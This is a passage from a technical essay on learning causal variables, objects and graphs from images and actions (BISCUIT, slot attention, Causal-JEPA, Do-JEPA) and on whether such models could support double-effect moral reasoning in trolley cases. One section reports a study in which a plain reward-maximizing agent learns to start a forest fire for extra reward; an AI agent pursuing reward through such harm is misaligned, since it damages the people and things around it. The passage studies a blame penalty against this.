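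*Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with iCITRIS, a method that uses the same kind of data but allows arrows within a time step. In experiments on three datasets, it accurately identified the variables and the graph. It assumes perfect interventions. Giving people helmets would not count as one, because their injuries would still depend on the impact. A faster camera is a simpler remedy where it works, but it can't help with events that are truly simultaneous, such as closing a door and shutting somebody in.

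### When only the action is known

A robot has a record of its own movements but may not know what they affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, therefore drop the target labels. The learner sees the previous frame, the next frame and a description R of the action, such as the position of the robot's arm. For each causal variable Cᵢ the method assumes an unknown yes-or-no interaction variable:

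Iᵢ = fᵢ(R, previous state)

Cᵢ follows its usual mechanism when Iᵢ is 0 and a second mechanism when Iᵢ is 1. The previous state matters because the same arm movement hits a cup only when the cup is in the way.

The variables can be identified because of the restriction to two mechanisms. Suppose two variables, C₁ and C₂, each have an average of 0 when untouched and 1 when touched, with Gaussian noise of equal variance. Passive data fit this pair and the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, w₁ = (C₁ − C₂)/√2 and w₂ = (C₁ + C₂)/√2, equally well. The table shows the averages once an agent starts touching the variables.

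| Touched | C₁ | C₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C₂ only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each true variable has two possible averages, while each rotated one has three. A yes-or-no variable allows only two, so the rotated pair does not fit the model.

With more variables, the theorem needs a further condition. Either an interaction must change more than a variable's average, for example by making it vary more widely, or its effect must depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable. A robot arm that knocks into moving objects usually meets the second condition, since the result depends on each object's own speed and position. Within a time step, the variables must also be independent of one another given the previous state and the interactions.

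### How few actions are enough

Each variable must also have a distinct pattern of interactions. Suppose an agent has m possible actions, and which variables each action touches does not depend on the state. Each variable then has a string of m zeros and ones showing which actions touch it. The theorem excludes any variable that every action touches or that none does, and any two variables whose strings are identical or exact opposites. There are 2ᵐ possible strings. Removing the two constant strings and counting each pair of opposites once leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1, the largest number of variables the theorem can cover in this case.

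Three actions are therefore enough for three variables, four for seven, and 11 for 1,023. In general, n variables need at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a robot can do nothing, press a switch that controls a lamp and a fan, or press another that controls the fan and a heater. The strings are 010 for the lamp, 011 for the fan and 001 for the heater, so all three are distinct even though no switch controls the fan alone.

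An earlier approach that Lippe and colleagues use for comparison needs at least 2n + 1 different settings for n variables, or 2,001 for 1,000 variables. BISCUIT's advantage shrinks when the effect of an action depends heavily on circumstances. In the worst case, every previous state needs its own set of actions.

This approach can help with the rusty lever, whose screech makes the man on the side track run. Suppose the recordings show bystanders who do nothing, who pull the lever and who shout. The lever's angle then has the string 010, and the man's position has 011. If the other conditions hold and the man reacts by the next frame, the learner can find both variables and discover that a pull affects both. The modeller then can't excuse a failed prediction by claiming afterwards that the pull was a different intervention.

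Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the previous and next frames into coordinates.
2. For each coordinate, a small network uses the action and the previous coordinates to estimate whether the action touched it.
3. A second network uses that estimate to predict the coordinate's average and spread in the next frame.
4. Training adjusts all the networks so that the decoder reproduces the frame and the predictions agree with the encoder.

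The estimate in the second step starts as a continuous number and gradually moves toward yes or no during training, because forcing it to be yes or no from the start gave worse results. Once the variables are known, conditional independence tests identify the causal arrows between them, all of which run from one time step to the next.

### Robots and kitchens

The first experiment used pictures divided into coloured tiles. The colours depended on six or nine hidden variables, and a robot arm touched the tiles. BISCUIT recovered the variables accurately even with the minimum number of distinct interactions, four for six variables and five for nine. The interactions it inferred matched the true ones with an F1 score of 98%. (F1 combines the share of real events found with the share of reported events that are real.)

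The second was a simulated robot with three fingers handling a cube. The causal variables included the cube's motion, the colours of the fingertips and the friction of several surfaces. The learner received the angles of the robot's motors at the current and previous time steps as the action. BISCUIT predicted the variables with an R² of 0.97, while the best of three alternatives reached 0.32. It did less well at detecting when a finger touched the cube, with an F1 score of 50%. Collisions happened in only about 5% of frames, and many of the errors were collisions reported one frame early. Collisions at different speeds also have different effects, so a single yes-or-no variable could not describe them fully.

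In the third, the agent worked in a simulated kitchen with 18 causal variables, such as the location of a plate and whether the microwave was on. The action was the position of a pixel on the object the agent used, as if somebody had clicked on it. BISCUIT scored 0.96 and the best alternative 0.63. BISCUIT's main failure was that it did not fully separate an egg from a plate. The two could never occupy the same place, and the agent could pick up only one at a time, so their positions were strongly correlated. A reasoner could have the same trouble judging what happened to each of two people whose situations were similarly correlated.

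Lippe and colleagues also edited the learned variables. They encoded two kitchen images and copied the stove's coordinates from one into the other. The decoded image showed a lit stove with a raw egg in the pan. The simulator never produces this scene, because the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on. A double-effect reasoner needs edits like this, which keep the act and remove one of its effects. It would then need the learned dynamics to work out what follows from the edited state, and decoding an image does not test those dynamics.

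The simulator cooks food instantly, but BISCUIT's model has no causal arrows between variables within a time step. If the stove comes on and the egg cooks between two frames, the model can represent the cooking only as a direct effect of the click, which leaves out the stove's effect on the egg.

### Actions as differences between images

A clicked pixel gives little information about what the agent did. Other researchers start with a word for the action and images from before and after it. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from such data, in which a learner has to name the action from the two images. It has 100,000 image pairs from simulated homes, covering seven types of action, including opening, turning on, cleaning and breaking, on 24 types of object. It also has 2,632 pairs from real kitchen videos.

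Brehmer and colleagues' theorem requires pairs in which everything apart from the intervention and its consequences stays the same. Liu and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most of a scene. An agent can open a drawer without disturbing the other objects, but the camera may move and a hand may block the view. Liu and colleagues use looser pairs, which they call "actionable counterfactuals".

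The benchmark tests generalization to new combinations of action and object, such as opening a drawer after training on opening doors and closing drawers, and to new kinds of object. On single-object images from the simulator, an ordinary neural network identified 96% of actions correctly for familiar combinations, 36% for new combinations, and 48% for new kinds of object. A classifier could identify the object from the network's representation of the action 87% of the time, so the network had partly learned which actions usually go with which objects.

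Penalizing information about the object raised the score on new combinations from 36% to 41%. Requiring the action to change only a few parts of the image representation raised it to 47%, but this method needed labels for the parts each action affects.

Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent the action by a subtraction:

δ = φ(image after) − φ(image before)

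Here φ is the encoder. Anything it represents identically in both images cancels, and the classifier receives only δ. During training, one penalty keeps most entries of δ near zero. Another term encourages similar δ vectors for the same action on different objects, such as opening a box and opening a door. For scenes with many objects, a second version computes a difference for each patch of the image and keeps the patches that changed most.

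The table gives the share of actions named correctly by the best version of each approach.

| Test | Best earlier result | Delta embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One object, new combinations | 47% | 95% |
| One object, new kinds of object | 54% | 75% |
| Simulated rooms, new kinds of object | 42% | 48% |
| Real kitchens, new kinds of object | 27% | 34% |

In the simulated rooms, the earlier method that scored 42% received a mask showing which object had changed, but delta embeddings did not. Methods that divided the scene into object slots reached at most 21%. Much of the improvement seems to come from subtraction. With one object of a new kind, the baseline scored 47%, and a network trained on differences with an ordinary classification loss scored 67%. The additional training terms raised that to 75%.

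The vectors for opening and closing pointed in exactly opposite directions, as did those for turning on and turning off, although the training data did not label these actions as opposites. But the tests cover only new objects and new pairings of object and action. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of action types, so it cannot recognize a type that was missing from its training data.

Alimisis and Diou accept that accuracy on real images is still too low for practical use, and that one vector per action cannot capture effects that depend on context. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, describes an agent that learns several causal graphs and the conditions under which each applies. The agent explores by intervening where it is least certain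 about the graphs' arrows. However, it is given the state variables, so it does not replace an encoder.

Because δ ignores the object, the vector for "break" is the same for a plate and a phone. This helps a learner handle new objects, but a double-effect reasoner also has to know whether the broken thing was a plate or an arm. The vector does not identify an agent either, since a draught closing a door can produce the same two images as a person closing it.

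### Commands, movements and acts

We can describe what a robot does as a motor command, a bodily movement or an act. A motor command to turn a joint by a certain angle normally produces a bodily movement, such as an arm straightening. Pushing someone is an act, and it requires another person to be there and to be moved. The same arm movement may push a person, push a door or touch nothing, and a robot can push a person with its arm, its base or a pole.

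Some recent robots learn from commands without using a variable to represent the act. In Chen, Ding and colleagues' *Zeva* (2026), the robot stores vectors that combine the controls it has executed with the changes that followed, and retrieves relevant ones before it acts again. On one benchmark, its cumulative success rate rose from 26% after the first attempt to 73% within four attempts, without changing the network's weights. These vectors help a robot adjust its grip, but they contain no yes-or-no statement to which a moral principle could apply.

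The table compares the information about actions in each kind of data. The classification in the last column is an inference from that information, since none of the papers discusses acts in the sense used in moral theory.

| Method | Information about the action | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Zeva | Controls the robot executed | Motor command |
| BISCUIT, three-fingered robot | Motor angles at two time steps | Bodily movement |
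| BISCUIT, kitchen | Pixel on the object used | Choice of an object to act on |
| Causal Triplet and delta embeddings | A word such as "open" and two images | Change in an object |
| CITRIS | Variables the intervention targeted | None |

None of them represents "pushing someone" as a single variable. BISCUIT comes closest, because its description R could record that the arm straightened, and an interaction variable could record that the movement affected the other person's position. Together these nearly describe a push while keeping the movement separate from its effect, which fits Sarmiento and colleagues' objection to including a death in the act of pulling a lever. HERA's first condition, that the act itself must be good or neutral, would then rule out little, because straightening an arm is neutral whoever stands in front of it. The interaction with the person would need its own negative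 value.

A modeller would still have several decisions to make. BISCUIT infers a separate interaction for each frame, so if a push lasts 20 frames, the modeller must decide which frames make up one act. Opening and closing a microwave can have the same interaction value, because the value shows only that the agent changed the door's usual behaviour. BISCUIT treats doing nothing as another value of R, whereas HERA gives refraining its own action variable. A robot that stumbles into someone may produce the same movement and contact as one that pushes on purpose.

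### An agent penalized for the harm it causes

Herlau's campfire agent avoids these difficulties because a person defines its acts, and it shows what an agent can learn once its acts are defined. The agent gets a reward of 10 for camping at the safe site, 20 for camping at the easier but unsafe site, and −100 if the forest burns down. The pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down anyway, so the total is −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely. An agent that only maximizes reward therefore camps at the unsafe site and starts the fire.

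In the causal model, the forest burns if the agent camps unsafely or the pyromaniac sets it alight. When both happen, neither is a but-for cause, because either alone would burn the forest. Herlau uses a fuller definition of causation, which counts unsafe camping as a cause because the fire would depend on it if the pyromaniac did nothing. By the same reasoning, the pyromaniac's act is also a cause. The agent must then learn which of these causes it can influence.

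It might seem enough to measure how much an action changes the probability of an event. But the episode ends when the forest burns. An agent that burns it down early never sees the pyromaniac act, so unsafe camping would appear to prevent the pyromaniac's crime. Herlau therefore measures time. For each state and action, the agent learns the expected number of steps, T, until an event occurs. Its blame for the event is

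B = 1 − T(action taken) / T(longest known delay)

If unsafe camping reduced the expected wait for a fire from 50 steps to one, the blame would be 0.98. The formula for later steps still uses the longest known delay, adjusted for the time that has passed, so an agent cannot escape blame for a disastrous action by behaving perfectly until the harm occurs. If the agent returns to a safe state, the blame disappears. A habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving is therefore not blamed for it.

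When the forest burns, the program finds all the causes in the model, computes the agent's blame for each, and multiplies the penalty of −100 by the largest of these values. After training, the agent's blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act, so unsafe camping is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Herlau trained 50 agents and ran each for 100 episodes. These agents camped safely, while agents that used ordinary reinforcement learning burned down the forest. When actions sometimes had no effect, the blame for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.74, but the agents still learned to camp safely.

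The rule concerns causing harm and does not distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. In both the switch and loop versions of the trolley problem, pulling the lever causes one death and leaving it alone causes five, so the agent would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. Unlike HERA, Herlau's formula also takes timing into account. HERA's but-for test does not count throwing the biggest person off the sinking boat as a cause of their death, because they would have died anyway. If the boat would have stayed afloat for another hour, Herlau's formula would assign almost full blame for hastening the death. Herlau calls this conception of blame rudimentary and suggests adding intention in future work.

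The agent learns which policy to follow and how its actions affect the timing of events. A person still supplies the causal model, its link to the agent's state, and the penalty. The experiment uses a small table of states instead of images.

BISCUIT and CITRIS both learn from what an agent's actions change, so they may not be able to replace the handwritten variables, which include the pyromaniac's decision, something the agent can't control. BISCUIT's theorem requires every variable to be affected by at least one action, and CITRIS would place the decision in the leftover group if no intervention targeted it. When the agent camps safely, that decision is the only cause of the fire, so it must be a separate variable for the agent to avoid blame.

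## Objects as the units of a causal model

The junction model has a single variable, D, for a death on the side track. This is enough as long as at most one person can stand there. Suppose Ann is on the main track and Bob is on the side track, so that Ann dies if nobody pulls the lever and Bob dies if somebody does. A variable that counts deaths equals 1 either way, so by the but-for test the pull causes no death. With one variable for each person, the pull causes Bob's death and prevents Ann's. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for harmful means also requires people to be represented separately, because it works by deleting one of them.

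Most of the methods discussed so far represent a scene as a fixed-length list in which each position has a fixed meaning. Object-centric learning instead represents a scene as a set of vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object.

### Why a fixed list fails

If a list of latent values reserves the first few coordinates for one person, the next few for another, and so on, it has no room for an extra person, and nothing determines who comes first. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the ordering problem with pictures of coloured balls. If two identical balls swap places, the image stays the same, so two different lists of latent values produce the same image, which most identifiability theorems assume never happens.

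The encoder's output must also jump suddenly. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square and the square rotates slowly by 90 degrees, the final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must output the same list for both. But each ball has moved to its neighbour's corner, so the list would have changed if the coordinates had followed the balls smoothly. The coordinates must therefore switch balls at some point during the rotation. When such a switch happens between a "before" image and an "after" image, it is impossible to tell which ball somebody changed.

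Mansouri and colleagues tested an ordinary image network trained with an earlier method, which learns from pairs of images taken before and after a small change. When each ball had its own colour to mark its place in the list, the learned coordinates had a mean correlation of at least 0.96 with the true positions. When the colours were random, the mean correlation was 0.40 for two balls, 0.25 for three and 0.21 for four.

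### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the standard way to obtain slots. It works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the image into N feature vectors, one for each location, which include information about position.
2. The model draws K starting slots at random from a single bell-curve distribution, whose mean and spread it learns.
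3. Each location divides its attention among the slots according to how well it matches them.
4. Each slot takes an average of the locations, weighted by the attention it received.
5. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value.
6. The model repeats the last three steps, normally for three rounds in total.

For location i and slot j, the attention and the average are

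- Mᵢⱼ = k(inputᵢ) · q(slotⱼ) / √D
- attnᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)
- updateⱼ = Σᵢ attnᵢⱼ v(inputᵢ) / Σᵢ attnᵢⱼ

where k, q and v are learned linear maps and D is the length of the vectors they produce. The sum in the second line runs over the slots, so the attention from each location adds up to 1, and one slot can gain a location only at the expense of the others. Suppose a location on Bob's coat scores 2 for one slot and 0 for another. The first slot gets 88% of its attention and the second 12%. The update then makes the first slot more like the coat. If this raises its score to 4, its share becomes 98%.

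During training, a decoder generates a picture and a mask from each slot separately, and the masks determine how the pictures combine into one image. The model is trained to reduce the difference between this image and the original, without object labels.

Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true outlines of the objects, using a score on which 0 is random and 100 is perfect. Slot attention scored 98.8 on rendered scenes with up to six objects and 91.3 on overlapping flat shapes. All slots share one format and start from the same distribution, so the number of slots can change after training. A model trained with seven slots still separated the objects well when given 11 slots and scenes with up to ten objects. When there were more slots than objects, the extra slots described only background.

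The order of the slots is arbitrary, so no object has to come first, but the same slot may hold Bob in one image and the trolley in the next. A reasoner therefore cannot attach a variable such as "Bob dies" to slot 3.

### Following an object through a video

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) extends slot attention to video. For each frame, a predictor moves the slots forward in time, taking their interactions into account. A corrector then runs slot attention on the new frame, starting from the predicted slots instead of random ones. The slot that represented Bob in the last frame therefore starts close to him in the new one and usually still represents him.

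These early models worked mainly on artificial scenes, and Locatello and colleagues expected complicated backgrounds and textures to cause problems. For video, *SAVi++* (2022) trains the slots to reproduce depth instead of colour. For still photographs, *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) replaces the pixels in the training target with features from a large image model trained without labels. These features depend more on what something is than on its exact colour, and with them the resulting model became the first unsupervised object-centric model to scale to standard collections of everyday photographs.

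Slot attention still has trouble with objects that disappear from view. It divides each slot's update by the total attention the slot receives, so even a slot whose object is hidden gets a full update, and whatever is now visible at that place overwrites it. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention a slot receives with the most it has received before. When attention falls far enough, the program freezes the part of the slot that records appearance, while a separate part continues to estimate position. The program learns to make this estimate from where hidden objects reappear.

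The method was tested on rendered scenes in which cones cover an object and sometimes carry it away. The object returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the method it was based on. If Bob steps behind a parked wagon and is assigned to a different slot when he comes out, a causal model built on the slots would record that one person vanished and another appeared. A program using this model could not then determine whether the person who was hit is the one who had been standing on the track.

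### When slots provably match objects

Good masks do not prove that the slots contain the right information. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gave the first identifiability theorem for objects, which makes two main assumptions about how the true slots produce an image.

Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Irreducibility means that a slot cannot contain two separate objects. To define it, Brady and colleagues count the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change as the values in a slot change. This count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, they require

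rank(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

Suppose a slot holds only Bob's position along the track. The pixels of his left half can change in one way, and so can those of his right half. Both halves follow the same position, so together they also change in only 1 way, which is less than 1 + 1. If the slot also held Ann's position, her pixels and his could change independently. Together they could change in 2 ways, which is not less than 1 + 1, so the slot would count as two objects.

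If both assumptions hold, an encoder recovers the objects provided that it is smooth and invertible and the corresponding decoder is compositional. Each learned slot is then an invertible function of exactly one true slot:

ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

This is block identifiability with one block for each object. The objects may be statistically dependent or cause one another's states, which suits a moral reasoner. But every combination of latent values must be possible. The egg and the plate that BISCUIT failed to separate would break this condition too, because they cannot occupy the same place.

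Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder f is from being compositional by adding up, over every pixel n and every pair of slots k and j,

‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ × ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

The sum is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. In 180 models trained on artificial data, those with a low sum and low reconstruction error recovered the true slots well. Slot attention and two other existing methods showed a similar pattern on simple images, although they were not trained to reduce the sum.

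The existing methods also broke a condition of the theorem, because their slots had room for more numbers than the true objects needed. The extra room appeared to hold information about other objects. A decoder that ignores this extra information can still produce a perfect image, but a program that changes Bob's slot to predict the effects might also change information about Ann.

Glass and reflections break compositionality because one pixel then shows two objects. Edges where one object partly hides another also break it. Later theory relaxes some of these limits. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) allows objects to interact to a limited degree in producing the image. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the learned slots remain correct for new combinations of objects. A program trained on pedestrians and on trolleys, but never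 on the two together, would need such a guarantee.

### The properties of each object

A correct slot for Bob may still mix his position with whether he is standing or lying down. Mansouri and colleagues separate such properties by combining slots with sparse changes. They start from pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed by an amount δ. A slot attention model finds the objects in both images, and one shared network converts each slot into a short list of properties, ẑ. The program then looks for the slot i in the first image and the slot j in the second that minimize

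‖ẑ′ⱼ − (ẑᵢ + δ)‖²

This matching step identifies the object that changed, even if the slots have switched order. Training lowers the minimum while keeping the slots good enough to rebuild the image. The changes must follow single coordinates, but the learner does not need to know what they are.

Because every object goes through the same network, a change to one object provides information about them all. For k objects with the same properties, the method needs k times fewer kinds of change than an encoder that outputs one long list. With four people and five properties each, it needs five instead of 20. If one property is whether a person is injured, the data still have to include an injury to someone, but not to every person.

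The table gives mean correlations between learned and true properties for four flat shapes. "Ordinary slots" were trained only to rebuild images, and Mansouri and colleagues then reduced these slots to their main directions of variation.

| Method | Position only | Position, colour, size and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One long list | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary slots | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Slots with sparse changes | 0.98 | 0.94 |

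Ordinary slots did well on position, probably because the image features already encode it. On rendered 3D scenes with four objects and the full set of properties, the new method scored 0.92 and ordinary slots scored 0.78. The scenes had at most four objects and plain backgrounds.

The theorem in *LinSlot* (2026) does not require pairs. It shows that the attributes within a slot can be recovered up to order, scale and a constant shift if each attribute contributes separately to the slot and the attributes vary independently. Among pedestrians, lying on the ground and being injured would not vary independently. Neither method learns causal arrows between the attributes.

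### Causal-JEPA: predicting an object from the others

To predict an act's effects, a program also needs to know how objects affect one another. A model trained to predict the next frame can often do well by predicting that each object will continue as before, so it may learn little about collisions. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) make this shortcut harder to use by hiding the history of some objects.

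JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a model that predicts the representation of a frame instead of its pixels. In Causal-JEPA, a fixed encoder first turns each frame into slots. For each selected object, the program hides that object's slots throughout the recent history except the earliest, which identifies the object. A network learns to fill in the hidden slots and predict all the future ones. If a rolling ball is hidden and another ball suddenly changes direction, the second ball's path is evidence of where the first one was. After training, the program predicts future slots from the complete history.

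Nam and colleagues first tested the model on CLEVRER, a set of artificial videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a certain object. Without masking, the system answered 47.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly. With four objects masked in training, it answered 68.8%, and its accuracy on all questions rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. The best number of objects to mask depended on the encoder. With a different encoder, masking two objects raised the counterfactual score from 41.1% to 60.2%, but masking four lowered it to 34.1%.

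Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test requires removing an object, so these questions are close to the ones a double-effect reasoner would ask. But Causal-JEPA extends the video as it actually happened instead of rerunning the scene without the object. A separate network, trained on CLEVRER questions, then works out the answer from the extended video. The improvement shows that the predicted slots contain more useful information about interactions, but not that the model itself can compute a counterfactual.

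The second test was Push-T, in which a simulated robot must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner searches for actions that bring the predicted slots close to those of the goal. The table shows how often the planner succeeded with each world model and how many numbers each model used to describe one moment.

| World model | Numbers per moment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
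| Slots with the same kind of predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots with a JEPA predictor, no masking | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Causal-JEPA performed almost as well as the patch-based model while using about 1% as many numbers to represent a scene, and it planned more than eight times faster. The planner compares only the end of each plan with the goal, so it would not penalize knocking something over on the way if the final state matched the goal.

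Nam and colleagues prove that the best predictor of a hidden object must use its "influence neighbourhood", the smallest set of other information sufficient to predict it. Despite the model's name, they do not claim to identify causes. The neighbourhood can include things that merely share a cause with the object, and it does not show the direction of influence. At the junction, the death on the side track and the survival of the five both depend on the trolley's route. If the route is out of view, each helps predict the other, although neither causes the other.

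In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) places Causal-JEPA among the causal and counterfactual world models. But Kim also restates the standard result that passive prediction does not determine what would happen under other actions without added assumptions or interventions. This result counts against relying on masking alone.

### Do-JEPA: changing the world instead of the view

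Masking an object changes what the model receives, while the recorded events stay the same. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change the events instead. They save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and start two runs from it. In one run the agent takes an action a, and in the other it takes a reference action a₀, which usually means doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two futures:

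Δz = z(a) − z(a₀)

Everything else is the same in both runs, so the difference is the effect of the action in that particular case. Saving the state replaces the first step in Pearl's procedure, where we had to infer the outside influences. The subtraction in Do-JEPA also cancels out the movement of a trolley that was already moving. Delta embeddings would include that movement in their difference, because they compare the scene before and after an action.

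When each slot corresponds to an object, the pairs provide further training signals. A slot that differs within a pair at the first step is a direct target of the action. If slot j starts to differ one step after slot i, i is a candidate cause of the change in j. The model should predict no effect on slots that never differ.

Resani and Shi tested these signals on an artificial system of four objects in a ring, where each object affects the next. Three irrelevant slots were strongly correlated with the action during training, and the test reversed this correlation. A model that only had to send each action into a single slot chose an irrelevant one every time. With training on direct targets, it chose the right object in 99.95% of cases. The order of the responses was then used to identify the causal arrows between the objects. The learned links ranked real arrows above false ones with a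 score of 0.975 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.624 without this training signal. At a fixed threshold, the model recovered exactly the four arrows of the ring.

This result depended on observing each step separately. In a second system, effects passed through up to four stages between frames. The F1 score for direct arrows was 0.999 with one stage per frame, 0.549 with two and 0.337 with four. The model's ordinary prediction error barely changed, so it did not reveal this drop. Resani and Shi point out that with two stages per frame, a chain from A to B to C gives the same data as a fork from A to both B and C. If C is the goal, B is a means to it in the chain but a side effect in the fork.

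Even with a fast camera, the timing rule could mislead a double-effect reasoner. Suppose that in the ordinary switch case, the trolley kills Bob one step before it would have reached the five. The two runs then differ first in whether Bob is alive and, one step later, in whether the five are. Bob's death becomes a candidate cause of the five's survival, although it contributed nothing to it.

Resani and Shi also trained models on images. They compared these with a model that received both runs of every pair but never had to predict the difference. Learning to predict the difference reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% on Push-T, and by about 20% in a task where a robot finger pushes a block, when the block's mass and friction changed. Training a model this way from the start made it about 50% worse at predicting what would actually happen next, but fine-tuning an existing model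 avoided this problem. With the slots that Causal-JEPA uses, Do-JEPA had 30% lower prediction error than masking and 12% lower error in the effects of actions that moved the block.

The models behind the first two image results describe the whole scene with a single vector, while the experiments that recovered known targets and arrows began with variables that already matched the objects. No experiment went from images to objects to a verified causal graph. Resani and Shi say they "do not recover causal variables or graphs from pixels". The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, because two real trials never match exactly and the difference between them would include chance variation as well as effects.

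### What slots leave out

In the junction model, P is 1 if anyone is standing on the side track. P is a relation between a person and a track, so no slot contains it. A program could compute P from the slots, but someone would first have to specify which slots are people, which slot is the track, and which coordinates give their positions. A predictor can use such relations implicitly through the attention between slots, but that does not give a reasoner a variable to set to 0.

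Another difficulty is that the parts of one object may occupy several slots. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots during training if they attend to nearly the same region. On one collection of photographs, this raised the average overlap between the true objects and the best-matching masks from 44% to 48%, which still leaves much room for error. A program that counts slots may count two deaths if Bob dies and his body takes up two slots, or one death if he and Ann both die but share a slot. There also isn't always one right way to divide a scene into objects. A reasoner may need the arm that pushes as well as the person it belongs to, and Brady and colleagues leave such hierarchies of parts and wholes to future work.

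Groups raise the same problem on a larger scale. The trolley model has one variable for the deaths of the five, while a slot model might give each person a slot or put all five in one. Chatzisavvas and colleagues start with seven or eight slots for everyday photographs, too few to give each person in a crowd their own. A group can also act together, as when the crew of the sinking boat throws somebody overboard, but a set of slots for the individual sailors has none for their joint decision.

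Finally, slots do not distinguish persons from things. Locatello and colleagues designed them so that any slot can hold any object, which helps with new scenes but means that Bob and a shop-window dummy on the track receive the same kind of vector. The features may well differ enough for a classifier to separate them, given labelled examples. Without those labels, a program can represent that the trolley struck an object but not that it harmed anyone. Slots are even less likely to capture what the people in the scene believe or intend, because a slot only has to record what is needed to redraw the image.

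## Telling a means from a side effect in a learned causal model

Suppose a learner has already found the three variables it needs for a trolley scene: L is 1 if someone pulls the lever, H is 1 if the trolley hits the person on the side track, and R is 1 if the five are rescued. To decide whether the harm is a means to the rescue or a side effect, the learner still has to find out how H and R are connected. Recordings of what people do and what happens next may not show how, however many there are.

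### Two models that fit the same data

In the ordinary switch case, pulling the lever sends the trolley away from the five whether or not it hits anyone:

- H := L
- R := L

In the loop case, the rescue also requires the hit:

- H := L
- R := L × H

The table covers every combination of L and H.

| Lever pulled (L) | Person hit (H) | Five rescued (R), switch | Five rescued (R), loop | When this happens |
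|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody pulls the lever |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Someone pulls the lever |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only if something else sets H |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only if something else sets H |

In both models H copies L, so anyone who watches bystanders, or controls the lever in an experiment, will see only the first two rows. Setting R from outside doesn't distinguish the models, because neither L nor H depends on it. The two models therefore give identical probabilities for all of these data, and collecting more cannot separate them. They differ only in the last row, where someone pulls the lever and nobody is hit. Yet double effect permits the pull in the switch case and forbids it in the loop case.

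Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a simpler equation for the loop, R := H, in which a hit is enough to save the five. The third row then differs too, but that row also requires something other than the lever to set H.

The proof depends on H copying L exactly. In the earlier junction model, someone is standing on the side track only half the time and the switch works nine times in ten. Under the switch equations, 45% of pulls would save the five without hitting anyone, compared with none under the loop equations. Ordinary film of the junction could therefore distinguish the two sets of equations, unless whatever clears the side track also affects the five, as a warning siren might.

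### Arrows that passive data leave open

Passive data can leave the direction of an arrow undetermined even without exact copying. A causal graph implies that some variables are independent once we know the values of certain others. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences.

Let T be 1 if the trolley leaves the main track. When a bystander diverts the trolley, T causes both the harm and the rescue:

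H ← T → R

Now suppose someone pushes a person in front of the trolley, and the impact knocks it off the main track:

H → T → R

In both graphs, H and R are correlated but become independent once we know T. We therefore cannot use the independences in passive data on these three variables to determine which graph is right, even though the harm is a side effect in the first and a means in the second.

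Passive data can reveal the direction of some causal links. Suppose hitting someone and a working brake can each stop the trolley, and neither affects the other. The two are independent overall, but if the trolley stopped and nobody was hit, the brake must have worked. This distinctive pattern appears in the data when a variable is a collider, meaning it has two causes that are not linked to each other. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders.

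Interventions can reveal which way the arrow between H and T runs. Suppose we keep the person from being hit. If the trolley leaves the main track as often as before, the arrow must run from T to H. If it now stays on the main track, the arrow runs from H to T. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) describes which graphs remain indistinguishable after a given set of interventions.

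The original switch and loop models are not Markov equivalent, because only the loop has a link between H and R. They still fit the same data because H doesn't vary once L is known, so it can't be correlated with R. Methods for learning graphs usually exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, but this assumption is false in the simplest trolley models.

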